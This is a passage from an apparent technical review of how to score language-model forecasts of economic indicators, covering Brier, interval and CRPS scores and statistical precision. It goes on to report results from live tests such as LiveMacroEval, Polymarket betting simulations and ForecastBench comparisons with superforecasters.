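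The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how calibration contributes to the Brier score. Suppose *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts state the probability *p*ₖ, and the event happens in a share *ō*ₖ of those cases. Let *ō* be the share of events that happen overall, called the base rate. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is reliability, which measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. The last is uncertainty, which depends only on the events.

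Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, 5 from a group of 50 unlikely events and 25 from a group of 50 more likely ones. The table compares four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Stated, unlikely cases | Stated, likelier cases | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated and informed | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
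| Exaggerates | 0% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Has the groups reversed | 50% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who always states 30% is calibrated but has no resolution. The one who exaggerates is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score. The last row shows that resolution does not depend on the probabilities assigned to the groups. This forecaster sorts the cases as well as the others but assigns the wrong probabilities, and swapping the two numbers would completely correct the forecasts.

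Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because uncertainty depends on the events. If only 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.17 of the informed forecaster above.

Small groups also distort the split of the Brier score into three terms. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten groups, chance alone produces an expected reliability term of about 0.017, which is larger than the penalty for exaggeration in the table. If the forecasts within a group differ, the three terms do not add up exactly to the Brier score.

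### Scoring ranges

Coverage is a poor target on its own. A forecaster could state a range from −100% to 100% in eight months out of ten, and an absurd range in the other two, to achieve a coverage of exactly 80%. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range with a stated probability of 1 − *α*, the score is

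(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from *y* to the nearest end of the range, if *y* lies outside it)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, and each percentage point between the outcome and the nearest end of a range that misses it adds 10 to the score. The analyst's range of 2.6% to 3.2% contained April's 3.1%, so its score is its width, 0.6. A narrower range of 2.8% to 3.0% would have missed by 0.1 and scored 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2. A range of 0% to 6% would have contained the outcome but scored 6.

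Forecast ranges can have better coverage but a worse score. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities, coverage at the 90% level rose from 63% to 85%, but the average interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better score, because its ranges were better placed.

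The answers to their questions ranged from fractions to very large numbers, so they applied the score to logarithms to keep the largest quantities from dominating. Inflation and GDP growth can be zero or negative, and such values have no logarithm, so the tester can instead score each indicator in its own units and compare the result with a benchmark.

### Scoring whole distributions

With a full distribution, the tester can check calibration at every probability level at once. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the model's forecast is a normal distribution with mean 2.9 and standard deviation 0.2, the outcome of 3.1 is one standard deviation above the mean and has a PIT of 0.84. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same outcome has a PIT of 0.98.

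If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run. They cluster near both ends when the forecast distributions are too narrow, in the middle when the distributions are too wide, and near 1 when outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts. Renda and colleagues used a coarse version of this check, counting how often the true value fell into each quarter of the stated distribution. The true value fell in the lowest quarter more than 25% of the time, so the models tended to overestimate.

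Even PIT values have the same weakness as a calibrated base rate. A forecaster who always states the historical distribution of inflation may produce them without knowing anything about the coming month. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy and calibration together. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

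The expression 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 if *x* is at least as large as the outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. For any threshold *x*, the squared gap is the Brier score of the forecast that inflation will be at most *x*, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same units as the economic indicator being forecast.

An equivalent formula is useful when the forecast consists of sampled values:

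CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Here, *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. If every draw is 2.9, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, 0.2. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses the CRPS for economic forecasts and describes it as a generalization of the mean absolute error.

The next table gives the CRPS for normal distributions centred on 2.9, for April's actual inflation rate and two alternatives.

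| Standard deviation | Outcome 2.9 | Outcome 3.1 | Outcome 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.145 | 0.544 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.120 | 0.487 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 0.133 | 0.398 |

The point error for April is 0.2 in every row, but a standard deviation of 0.2 scores better than 0.1, which put less probability on values around 3.1, and better than 0.4, which spread the probability too thinly. The best standard deviation for this outcome would have been about 0.24, close to the 0.23 implied by the analyst's 80% range. One month isn't enough to establish that 0.24 is the right width in general, since the narrowest distribution would have scored best if the outcome had been 2.9.

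The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* prefers the CRPS because it rewards forecasts that put probability near the outcome and is less sensitive to extreme cases. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an outcome of 3.5 would get a log score of −16.6, compared with −0.6 for 3.1, so that single month could decide a whole comparison. Some users may want such a heavy penalty, for instance if they would face ruinous losses from an outcome to which the forecast gave almost no probability.

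### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, as the earlier example of a 30% chance suggested. In general, someone who believes that an event has a probability *q* but states *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*.

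Scoring forecasts by the absolute gap instead of the squared one would remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 30% and a better score of 0.30 by saying 0%. This rule would reward forecasters for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1, so a tester's rankings would favor models that round their probabilities over those that report them as they are.

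The interval score and the CRPS are also proper. Suppose inflation varies around 2.9 with a true standard deviation of 0.2. Over many months, a forecaster who states 0.2 gets the lowest average CRPS, about 0.113, compared with 0.122 for one who overstates certainty with 0.1 and 0.131 for one who understates it with 0.4.

These results concern the average score. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster can benefit from exaggerating, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first. A language model may not be optimizing its score unless its developers trained it to, as Qin and Andriushchenko suggest doing with their version of the interval score. A proper rule is still the right choice for testing such a model, because no other forecast can beat the true probabilities on average.

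### Fourteen releases

All of these scores are averages, and their precision depends on the number of independent outcomes. If an 80% range really has a coverage of 80%, its observed coverage over 14 independent monthly releases has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 14) ≈ 0.107

or about 11 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see 9 or 13 of the 14 outcomes fall inside the ranges, which is a coverage of 64% or 93%.

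Suppose the tester rejects the 80% claim if 8 or fewer outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges. A calibrated forecaster would fail this test only 4% of the time, but a forecaster whose ranges cover only 60% of outcomes would pass it about 49% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the measured coverage to 5 points would take 64 months, and reducing it to 3 points would take almost 15 years.

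Asking a model for the same forecast more often barely improves the estimate of its calibration. Alam and colleagues queried GPT-4 Turbo hourly for 414 days, or almost 10,000 times if no request failed. If each request had asked for an 80% range, treating the answers as independent would have given a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the share of ranges that contained the published number. The correct standard error would still be close to 11 points, because all the ranges for one month are compared with the same published number and would mostly contain it or miss it together.

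They avoided this mistake by averaging the hourly forecasts within each month before scoring them. However, the resulting score measures the error of the monthly average, and a person who asks for only one forecast can expect a somewhat larger error.

Zhao and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of nowcasts but name the small number of data releases as a main limitation. One of their scores is based on simulated hourly bets on the outcome. For GDP growth in the period labelled March 2026, it includes 1,423 bets based on GPT-5's nowcasts. These bets show how the forecast compared with market prices as the weeks passed, but they are not separate tests of whether GPT-5 can forecast GDP, because one published figure decided them all.

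Testers waiting for more releases may be tempted to check the results after each one. If there is no real difference, a tester who applies a test with a 5% error rate after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find one about 19% of the time. Some tests stay valid however often someone checks the results, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) takes up this approach for inflation. A simpler safeguard is to fix the number of releases in advance.

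### Overlapping horizons and shared shocks

Year-ahead forecasts made every month cover overlapping periods. A forecast of twelve-month inflation made in May 2026 covers price changes up to May 2027, and one made in June covers those up to June 2027. The two periods share eleven months, so a jump in oil prices in autumn 2026 would affect both errors. If the unpredictable price changes in each month are similar in size and unrelated to one another, the variance of the average error is about twelve times what it would be without the overlap. Five years of monthly forecasts then provide about as much information about bias as five independent forecasts.

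The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for this by including the covariances in *V*, but it has to estimate them from the same short record. Scoring only one forecast a year removes most of the overlap but leaves very few observations.

Adding indicators collects outcomes faster, but indicators share shocks. Higher petrol prices, for example, raise consumer prices, producer prices and the dollar value of retail sales together. A test with sixteen monthly indicators over 14 months has 224 outcomes. If the hits and misses of any two indicators in the same month correlate at 0.3, each month's sixteen outcomes count as only 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9 independent ones. The whole test then has about 41 independent outcomes, and the standard error of the hit rate for an 80% range is 6 percentage points, rather than the 2.7 it would be with 224 independent outcomes.

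The tester can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating one average score per month and using the variation between months to estimate the standard error. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times with replacement to see how much the result changes. The tester should redraw whole months, because redrawing single forecasts would treat the sixteen indicators as unrelated. Neither method can account for conditions missing from the sample, so if the 14 months contain no recession, the standard error gives little information about how the model would do in one.

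### Choosing the benchmark

Forecasts look better when compared with a weak benchmark. Renda and colleagues compared estimates of job statistics by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with estimates from random samples of the underlying data. The model's estimate was closer to the truth in 37% of cases when the sample had five job postings, but in 9% when it had thirty. Hobor and colleagues found that models beat a constant answer of 50% on 89% of questions about personality traits. Most of these questions asked for the share of people with an extreme trait, so 50% was easy to beat.

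For inflation, repeating the last published rate is a sensible minimum benchmark. Comparing the language model with a statistical model that uses only the indicator's past values shows whether the language model adds anything to ordinary extrapolation. The consensus forecast and the Cleveland Fed's nowcast set a higher standard because they use more recent and more varied information.

The benchmark should use information from the same date as the model. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for each month's inflation only during that month, so they dropped the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts from after the month ended. Zhao and colleagues fitted their statistical benchmark at the start of each forecasting period, weeks or months before the release, while the models could keep searching for news. Some of a model's advantage over that benchmark could come from newer data rather than better judgement.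 The consensus is closer in timing to a model's last nowcast, because Bloomberg collects the estimates in the final week.

Both forecasters also have to answer the same questions. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions from Hobor and colleagues, usually because it ran out of tokens before answering. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At the highest setting, it answered every question and its median error was 24.2%. The error was higher because the model had mostly answered the easier questions at the low setting, not because the extra reasoning made it worse. A fair comparison would have used only the questions it answered at both settings.

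## Results of live tests on economic indicators and other events

Much of the live evidence on economic indicators comes from LiveMacroEval, a test that Zhao and colleagues ran on sixteen US indicators. On releases from December 2025 to May 2026, the best of four models did about as well as the consensus forecast. The other three did worse, mainly because of their forecasts for inflation and retail sales. On elections, conflicts and other events, the best systems now score close to the best human forecasters, but there is little evidence that their forecasts add information beyond the market prices they are given.

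### Sixteen indicators and four agents

In this test, an agent is a language model that decides for itself when to search the web. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion and 80 billion parameters. The sixteen indicators covered output, household spending and prices, the labour market, and housing. Every hour, from the last week of the month in question until the release, the researchers sent each agent two requests that together covered all the indicators. They asked for one number per indicator, without a range or probability, so the test can't measure calibration.

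The forecasts cover November 2025 to March 2026. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many releases they scored, but the number is probably between 49 and 77. One of their checks uses 196 combinations of agent, indicator and month, or 49 per agent. Fifteen monthly indicators over five months, plus two quarterly GDP figures, would make 77.

The tests compared the agents with the Bloomberg consensus on every indicator and with nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks. The Atlanta, New York and St. Louis banks forecast GDP, Cleveland forecasts consumer prices, and Chicago forecasts unemployment. The comparison also included an ARIMA model, which extrapolates from an indicator's past values.

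To check that web search worked, Zhao and colleagues kept asking GPT-5 about three indicators for five days after their release. Its answers moved to the published figures within a day. They conclude that errors before the release come mostly from forecasting, not from failed searches. They may underestimate search failures, because a widely reported headline figure is much easier to find than the scattered data needed to predict it.

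### A score based on share prices

Zhao and colleagues weighted each indicator by how strongly share prices react to it. If they had instead added up squared errors in each indicator's own units, existing home sales would have made up 45% of the total.

Let *X* be the released value, *C* the consensus and *σ* the standard deviation of past surprises for that indicator. The standardized surprise is *S* = (*X* − *C*)/*σ*. Zhao and colleagues measured the return *r* on S&P 500 futures, which track large US companies' share prices, from five minutes before a release to thirty minutes after it. Using 2,163 release times from 2010 to October 2025, they fitted

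*r* = *βS* + error

An inflation figure one standard deviation above the consensus lowered share prices by about 0.11% on average. For the live test, they kept *β* fixed and replaced the released value with the agent's last nowcast *N*, which gives a predicted return of *r̂* = *β*(*N* − *C*)/*σ*. The LiveMacro Score compares the agent's squared errors with those of the consensus:

Score = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*), with *A* = Σ *r*² and *B* = Σ (*r* − *r̂*)²

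The consensus implies a surprise of zero and therefore a return of zero, so its squared error is *r*². A score of 0 means that the agent did as well as the consensus, a positive score means that it did better, and +1 would mean that its nowcasts predicted every share-price movement exactly.

The score therefore measures how well nowcasts fit the stock market's reaction, not how close they are to the released value. In the running example, the model forecast 2.9%, the consensus was 3.0% and the agency published 3.1%. Suppose *σ* is 0.1 points. The formula then predicts that shares will fall by 0.11% based on the actual surprise, but rise by 0.11% based on the model's nowcast. If shares fall by 0.30%, a perfect nowcast scores +0.44 and the model scores −0.31. But if unrelated news pushes shares up by 0.20%, the perfect nowcast scores −0.42 and the model scores +0.68. These chance effects tend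 to cancel out over hundreds of releases, but may not over a few dozen.

The weights also concentrate the test on a few indicators. Consumer price inflation carries 33% of the weight, and the ISM index, a survey of manufacturers, carries 28%. Each has about five releases, so about ten releases account for three-fifths of the weight.

The next table gives the scores for the agents' last nowcasts before each release and for two alternatives that Zhao and colleagues also calculated.

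| Forecaster | Last nowcast | Average over the last five nowcasts | Median nowcast of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.119 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 |

GPT-5 is the only agent with a positive score, and only when scored on its last nowcast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly beats the ARIMA model in the first column but loses to it in the last. The scores differ between columns partly because economists can revise their estimates until the release, while the earlier nowcasts could not use the latest news. The differences also show how much an agent's answer can vary from hour to hour.

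Zhao and colleagues call GPT-5's result a tie because its 90% interval includes zero. They calculated the intervals in the first column by varying *β* within its estimated uncertainty while keeping the releases fixed. Those intervals therefore leave out the main source of doubt, which is that a different five months of releases could have produced different scores.

### What a tie with the consensus shows

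A score of +0.004 means that GPT-5's nowcasts reduced the squared error in predicted returns by 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues do not report what perfect nowcasts would have scored, which we need to know to judge that figure, but their smaller test on releases from July 9 to August 7, 2026 allows a rough estimate. In that month, the share-price movements that the formula predicts from the actual surprises were about 0.475 times as large as the movements that occurred (both measured as root mean squares). If the market reacts on average as the formula assumes, perfect nowcasts would have reduced the squared error by 0.475², or about 23%, and scored 0.23 / (2 − 0.23) ≈ 0.13.

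On the same assumptions, an agent whose market-weighted squared error was twice the consensus's would score about −0.10 on average. Large differences in accuracy therefore produce small differences in the score, which random share-price movements can easily hide. The tie suggests that GPT-5's errors on the heavily weighted indicators were similar in size to the economists', but it can't show this precisely.

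An agent that copied the consensus would score exactly zero, so a tie could also come from copying. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agents could not retrieve the Bloomberg consensus because only subscribers can access it. But for the summer test, the researchers took the consensus from Investing.com, a public website that GPT-5 also cited among its sources that summer. The nowcasts themselves are better evidence against copying. The agents' final figures differed from the consensus by a median of 0.42 standard deviations, and by at least one standard deviation in a quarter of cases. The gap didn't shrink as the release approached. The agents may have used the consensus as one input, but they did not simply repeat it.

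### Inflation and turning points

The consensus forecasts for inflation left little room for improvement. They missed the consumer price figure by at most 0.1 percentage points in four of the five months, and were exactly right in four of the five for the PCE price index, the measure that the Federal Reserve targets. The four agents' average score was −0.044, and Zhao and colleagues attribute 87% of this shortfall to consumer prices, the PCE index and retail sales. GPT-5 was the only agent to improve on the consensus for consumer prices, and its best results were on output, especially the survey of manufacturers.

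The released inflation rate for March 2026 was 3.3%. The agents' final nowcasts were 3.30% from GPT-5, 3.20% from Qwen3-235B and 3.42% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 2.70% from Qwen3-80B, which had given the most stable answers in the week before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-80B was tracking core inflation, which excludes food and energy and stayed at 2.6%, and so missed a jump in petrol prices.

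All four agents did badly when an indicator changed direction sharply. The table shows the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the previous month.

| Forecaster | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released value | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
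| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

Every agent had a larger error than the consensus in all three cases. For retail sales, the agents' nowcasts were within 0.2 points of one another but at least 1.1 points below the released value, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also plot plain squared errors for the February and March figures. Close to the release, all four agents were more accurate than the consensus on payroll employment, producer prices and the survey of service companies. None beat the consensus on consumer prices, the PCE index, consumer spending or retail sales. The agents' average contribution to the LiveMacro Score on payrolls was still slightly negative. This may be because the average covers all the months, not only February and March, but share prices may also have moved for other reasons when the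 jobs report came out.

### Betting against a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. On Polymarket, one such market, each contract on an indicator covers a range of possible values. Zhao and colleagues simulated a $1 bet every hour on the range that contained the agent's nowcast. A bet at price *p* buys 1/*p* contracts, so the average return over *N* bets is

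Return = (1/*N*) Σ (1/*p* if the range wins, otherwise 0) − 1

A forecaster profits by choosing the right range when other traders think it unlikely. The table shows the results for February and March inflation, with 375 hourly bets for each forecaster.

| Forecaster | February bets won | Return over both months |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | 100% | +91.5% |
| Consensus | 71% | +44.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | 70% | +11.2% |
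| Qwen3-235B | 42% | +1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | −40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | −72.0% |

This ranking is very different from the ranking by last nowcast. GPT-5's last nowcast for March was exactly right, but the model lost money on that month because most of its earlier nowcasts fell in the wrong range. Qwen3-80B lost all 128 of its March bets but still made a profit overall because it had been right about February.

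The size of a forecast's error also doesn't affect whether a bet wins. On unemployment, the consensus forecast was close to the released rate but fell in the wrong range both times, so it lost every bet. Qwen3-235B also lost every bet, because it kept forecasting 3.9% when the rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best return on the unemployment bets, well above the Chicago Fed's.

On GDP, all four agents made a profit and three beat the Atlanta Fed, but the New York Fed did best. For more than four days, its nowcast was in the eventual winning range, 2.0% to 2.5%, while contracts for that range cost about 11 cents. Each of those 110 hourly bets returned about nine dollars. A prolonged mistake by other traders can therefore decide the ranking. All the returns depended on five published numbers: one GDP figure, two inflation rates and two unemployment rates.

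The market may also have been easy to beat. Polymarket's total trading volume was $69,472 for January inflation and $308,214 for March unemployment, so a few traders could have moved the prices.

Market prices may be more useful as benchmark forecasts than as bets to win. If contracts for inflation of 2.9%, 3.0%, 3.1% and 3.2% cost 10, 40, 35 and 15 cents, the prices imply a probability for each value and a mean forecast of about 3.06%. A tester could use the CRPS to compare this distribution with one from a language model. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) studies the markets on another exchange, Kalshi. Zhao and colleagues cite it to support the view that such prices are a good benchmark because traders update them continuously and they cover the whole distribution.

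### How far to depart from the consensus

In the summer test, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5: a single agent, the same agent with a financial-analysis plug-in but without the paid data that some of its tools need, and a team of three copies of the model. In the team, a researcher collected a figure and sources for each indicator, a verifier searched again and recalculated the numbers, and a coordinator combined the two estimates. A team run took about fifteen minutes and used an average of 173 web searches.

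The table also gives a second score, which replaces the actual share-price movement with the movement the formula predicts from the actual surprise. This removes share-price noise, so a perfect nowcast scores +1. A score of *c* on this scale means the forecaster's weighted squared error was (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) times that of the consensus. Predicted surprises are measured in standard deviations of past surprises.

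| Forecaster | LiveMacro Score | Score without share-price noise | Squared error relative to consensus | Average size of predicted surprise | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, single agent | −0.080 | −0.404 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Claude with plug-in | −0.055 | −0.297 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Claude, team | +0.020 | +0.019 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5, single agent | −0.118 | −0.267 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 54% |
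| ARIMA | −0.611 | −0.853 | 12.6 | 1.60 | 38% |

GPT-5 had tied with the consensus on the earlier releases but did clearly worse than the consensus that month. The team was the only forecaster to beat the consensus, and its advantage came largely from staying close to the consensus forecasts. GPT-5 was right about the direction of surprises as often as the team was, but it predicted surprises three times as large.

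Some algebra shows why size matters. Let *p* be the surprise an agent predicts, meaning its nowcast minus the consensus, and let *s* be the actual surprise. The consensus misses by *s* and the agent by *s* − *p*. Since (*s* − *p*)² = *s*² − 2*ps* + *p*², the agent has the smaller mean squared error only if

average of *ps* > ½ × average of *p*²

The left side is large when the agent correctly predicts the direction of surprises, especially large ones. The right side is the penalty for departing from the consensus, and it grows with the square of the departure. If an agent doubles all its predicted surprises, the left side doubles but the right side quadruples.

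Zhao and colleagues express the same condition using two ratios. The position size is *κ* = √(Σ*p*² / Σ*s*²), and the directional alignment is *φ* = Σ*ps* / √(Σ*p*² Σ*s*²). The agent beats the consensus exactly when *κ* < 2*φ*, which becomes the inequality above when both sides are multiplied by √(Σ*p*² Σ*s*²). Their *p* and *s* include the market weights, and for the LiveMacro Score the actual return replaces *s*. The team had *κ* = 0.10 and *φ* = 0.25, so it met the condition easily. The single agent had *κ* = 0.34 and *φ* = −0.08, so it failed. When *φ* is negative, shrinking the predicted surprises reduces the loss but can't produce a gain.

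An agent that predicts the direction of surprises correctly only slightly more than half the time should depart only slightly from the consensus. Suppose every actual surprise *s* has a size of 0.62 standard deviations, the average in this test, and an agent always predicts a surprise of size *p* and gets the direction right 54% of the time. The average of *ps* is then 0.62*p* × (0.54 − 0.46), and the agent beats the consensus only if *p* is below about 0.10. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26 in size. Its positive scores must therefore come from being right on larger surprises or more heavily weighted indicators, which could be luck in a single month.

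One month contains about one release of each indicator, so the difference between 54% and 38% is two or three releases. The team's lead over the single agent on the LiveMacro Score was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.21. On the score without share-price noise, the lead was 0.42 and the interval excluded zero. The team was probably more accurate than the single agent that month, but there is no good evidence that it would keep beating the consensus.

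The verifier may have helped simply by providing a second estimate. When two estimates differ, a compromise between them is closer to the consensus than the more extreme one. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the smaller predicted surprises. Comparing the verifier's results with the average of two separate runs of the single agent would show whether checking the numbers adds anything beyond providing a second estimate.

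### Models with and without current information

These results look much better than those of GPT-4 Turbo, whose mean squared error in a live test without web access was about seven times that of the Cleveland Fed. The two sets of results are compatible, because the agents in LiveMacroEval were newer models, forecast a different period, and could look up the recent data that GPT-4 Turbo lacked. Neither test ran the same model with and without web access, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the search tool. In both tests, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast of consumer prices did better than every language model.

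The Colombian central bank's project may eventually separate these effects. Garavito-Acosta and colleagues run six versions of the same forecasting task every day, each with a different set of information:

- inflation data that the model finds by web search
- the official history of inflation, without web access
- the histories of inflation, the exchange rate, the policy interest rate and GDP
- these four series plus wider data, such as producer prices, the unemployment rate and oil prices
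- the same data plus economic rules that the forecasts must satisfy
- the same data and rules plus current news from the web

The live forecasts began between February and April 2026, depending on the version, so the last outcomes for the first 24-month forecasts will arrive in early 2028.

The GPT forecasts come from GPT-4o in the first five versions and GPT-4.1 in the last, so any improvement in the last version could come from the newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes forecasts in all six versions, so it provides a cleaner test. In the version with news, Gemini also searches for news for both models. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but a misleading summary would affect both forecasts and make them agree.

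Garavito-Acosta and colleagues also review other tests and describe the evidence on GDP as mixed. André and colleagues (2025) compared language-model nowcasts of GDP with those from the Banque de France's econometric models. Requests in English produced smaller errors, while asking for an explanation had little effect on accuracy. The review also reports that Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) obtained competitive nowcasts from Gemini with web search.

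Language models also had difficulty forecasting sharp changes in other countries. In a retrospective test on Argentina, GPT-4o mini did about as well as a survey of economists when inflation was moderate. It predicted the direction of sudden accelerations but underestimated the largest ones. The economists underestimated them too, but by less. In a study of India, neither the language models nor the conventional methods predicted the sharp fall in inflation in July 2025.

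Models that work directly with numbers are another point of comparison. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, trained one on a large collection of economic series. *BISTRO* (2026) compares the model's inflation forecasts with a simple extrapolation from the latest value in a retrospective test. For the United States, the model was more accurate at three, six and twelve months ahead but not at one month, the horizon closest to a nowcast. The title of a lecture by the Czech National Bank's governor, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, makes a broader claim. Any comparison of such models with LiveMacroEval's agents would need to use the same releases and information dates.

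### ForecastBench

ForecastBench extends live testing to many other events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks for probabilities on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others automatically from data on subjects including armed conflicts, share prices and the economy. The economic data come from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. A question generated from FRED might be whether a series will be higher on a given date than it is today. This tests whether a model can predict the direction of a series, but not whether it can predict how the figure will differ from the consensus forecast.

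The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that this median had a Brier score of 0.081 in late 2025, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

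In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning, so its score can't be attributed to any single language model. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. On the database questions, 17 systems ranked above them in preliminary results.

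The evidence that these AI systems are as accurate as the superforecasters is limited. Tests of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of them. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the estimated difficulty of the questions. If it underestimates how hard the 2024 questions were, the superforecasters look worse than they are, and collecting more answers from new systems would not fix this. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, and the institute says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment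 sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the result.

Leaderboards often give these results on the Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. The formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score) gives these values. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a company blog post, reports a weekly standing in which the superforecasters were still first overall with 69.3, or a Brier score of about 0.094 by the formula. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites a standing in which they led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. The order changes as questions resolve, so a claim about who is ahead should specify the date and type of question.

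Claims of parity from other tests have had similar problems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. That result came from a retrospective test on two rounds of ForecastBench, and the system's developers acknowledged possible leakage. Their live test covered 64 markets over eleven days in August 2025, and they considered that sample too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

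The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also planned questions that ask for quantiles, which would let testers check whether ranges for numerical outcomes are calibrated.

### Forecasts compared with the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters with the price, using results up to August 11, 2026. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 scored worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without such a correction, 500 tests with a 5% error rate would produce about 25 false successes even if every forecaster were exactly as good as the price.

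Forecasts can score worse than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. The condition for beating the consensus also applies here, with *p* as the forecast minus the market price and *s* as the outcome (0 or 1) minus the price. Forecasts beat the price when the average of *ps* exceeds half the average of *p*². They add information whenever the average of *ps* exceeds zero, because moving the price a small step towards the forecast would then reduce the average squared error. If the average of *ps* falls between these two thresholds, the forecasts differ from the price in a useful direction but by too much.

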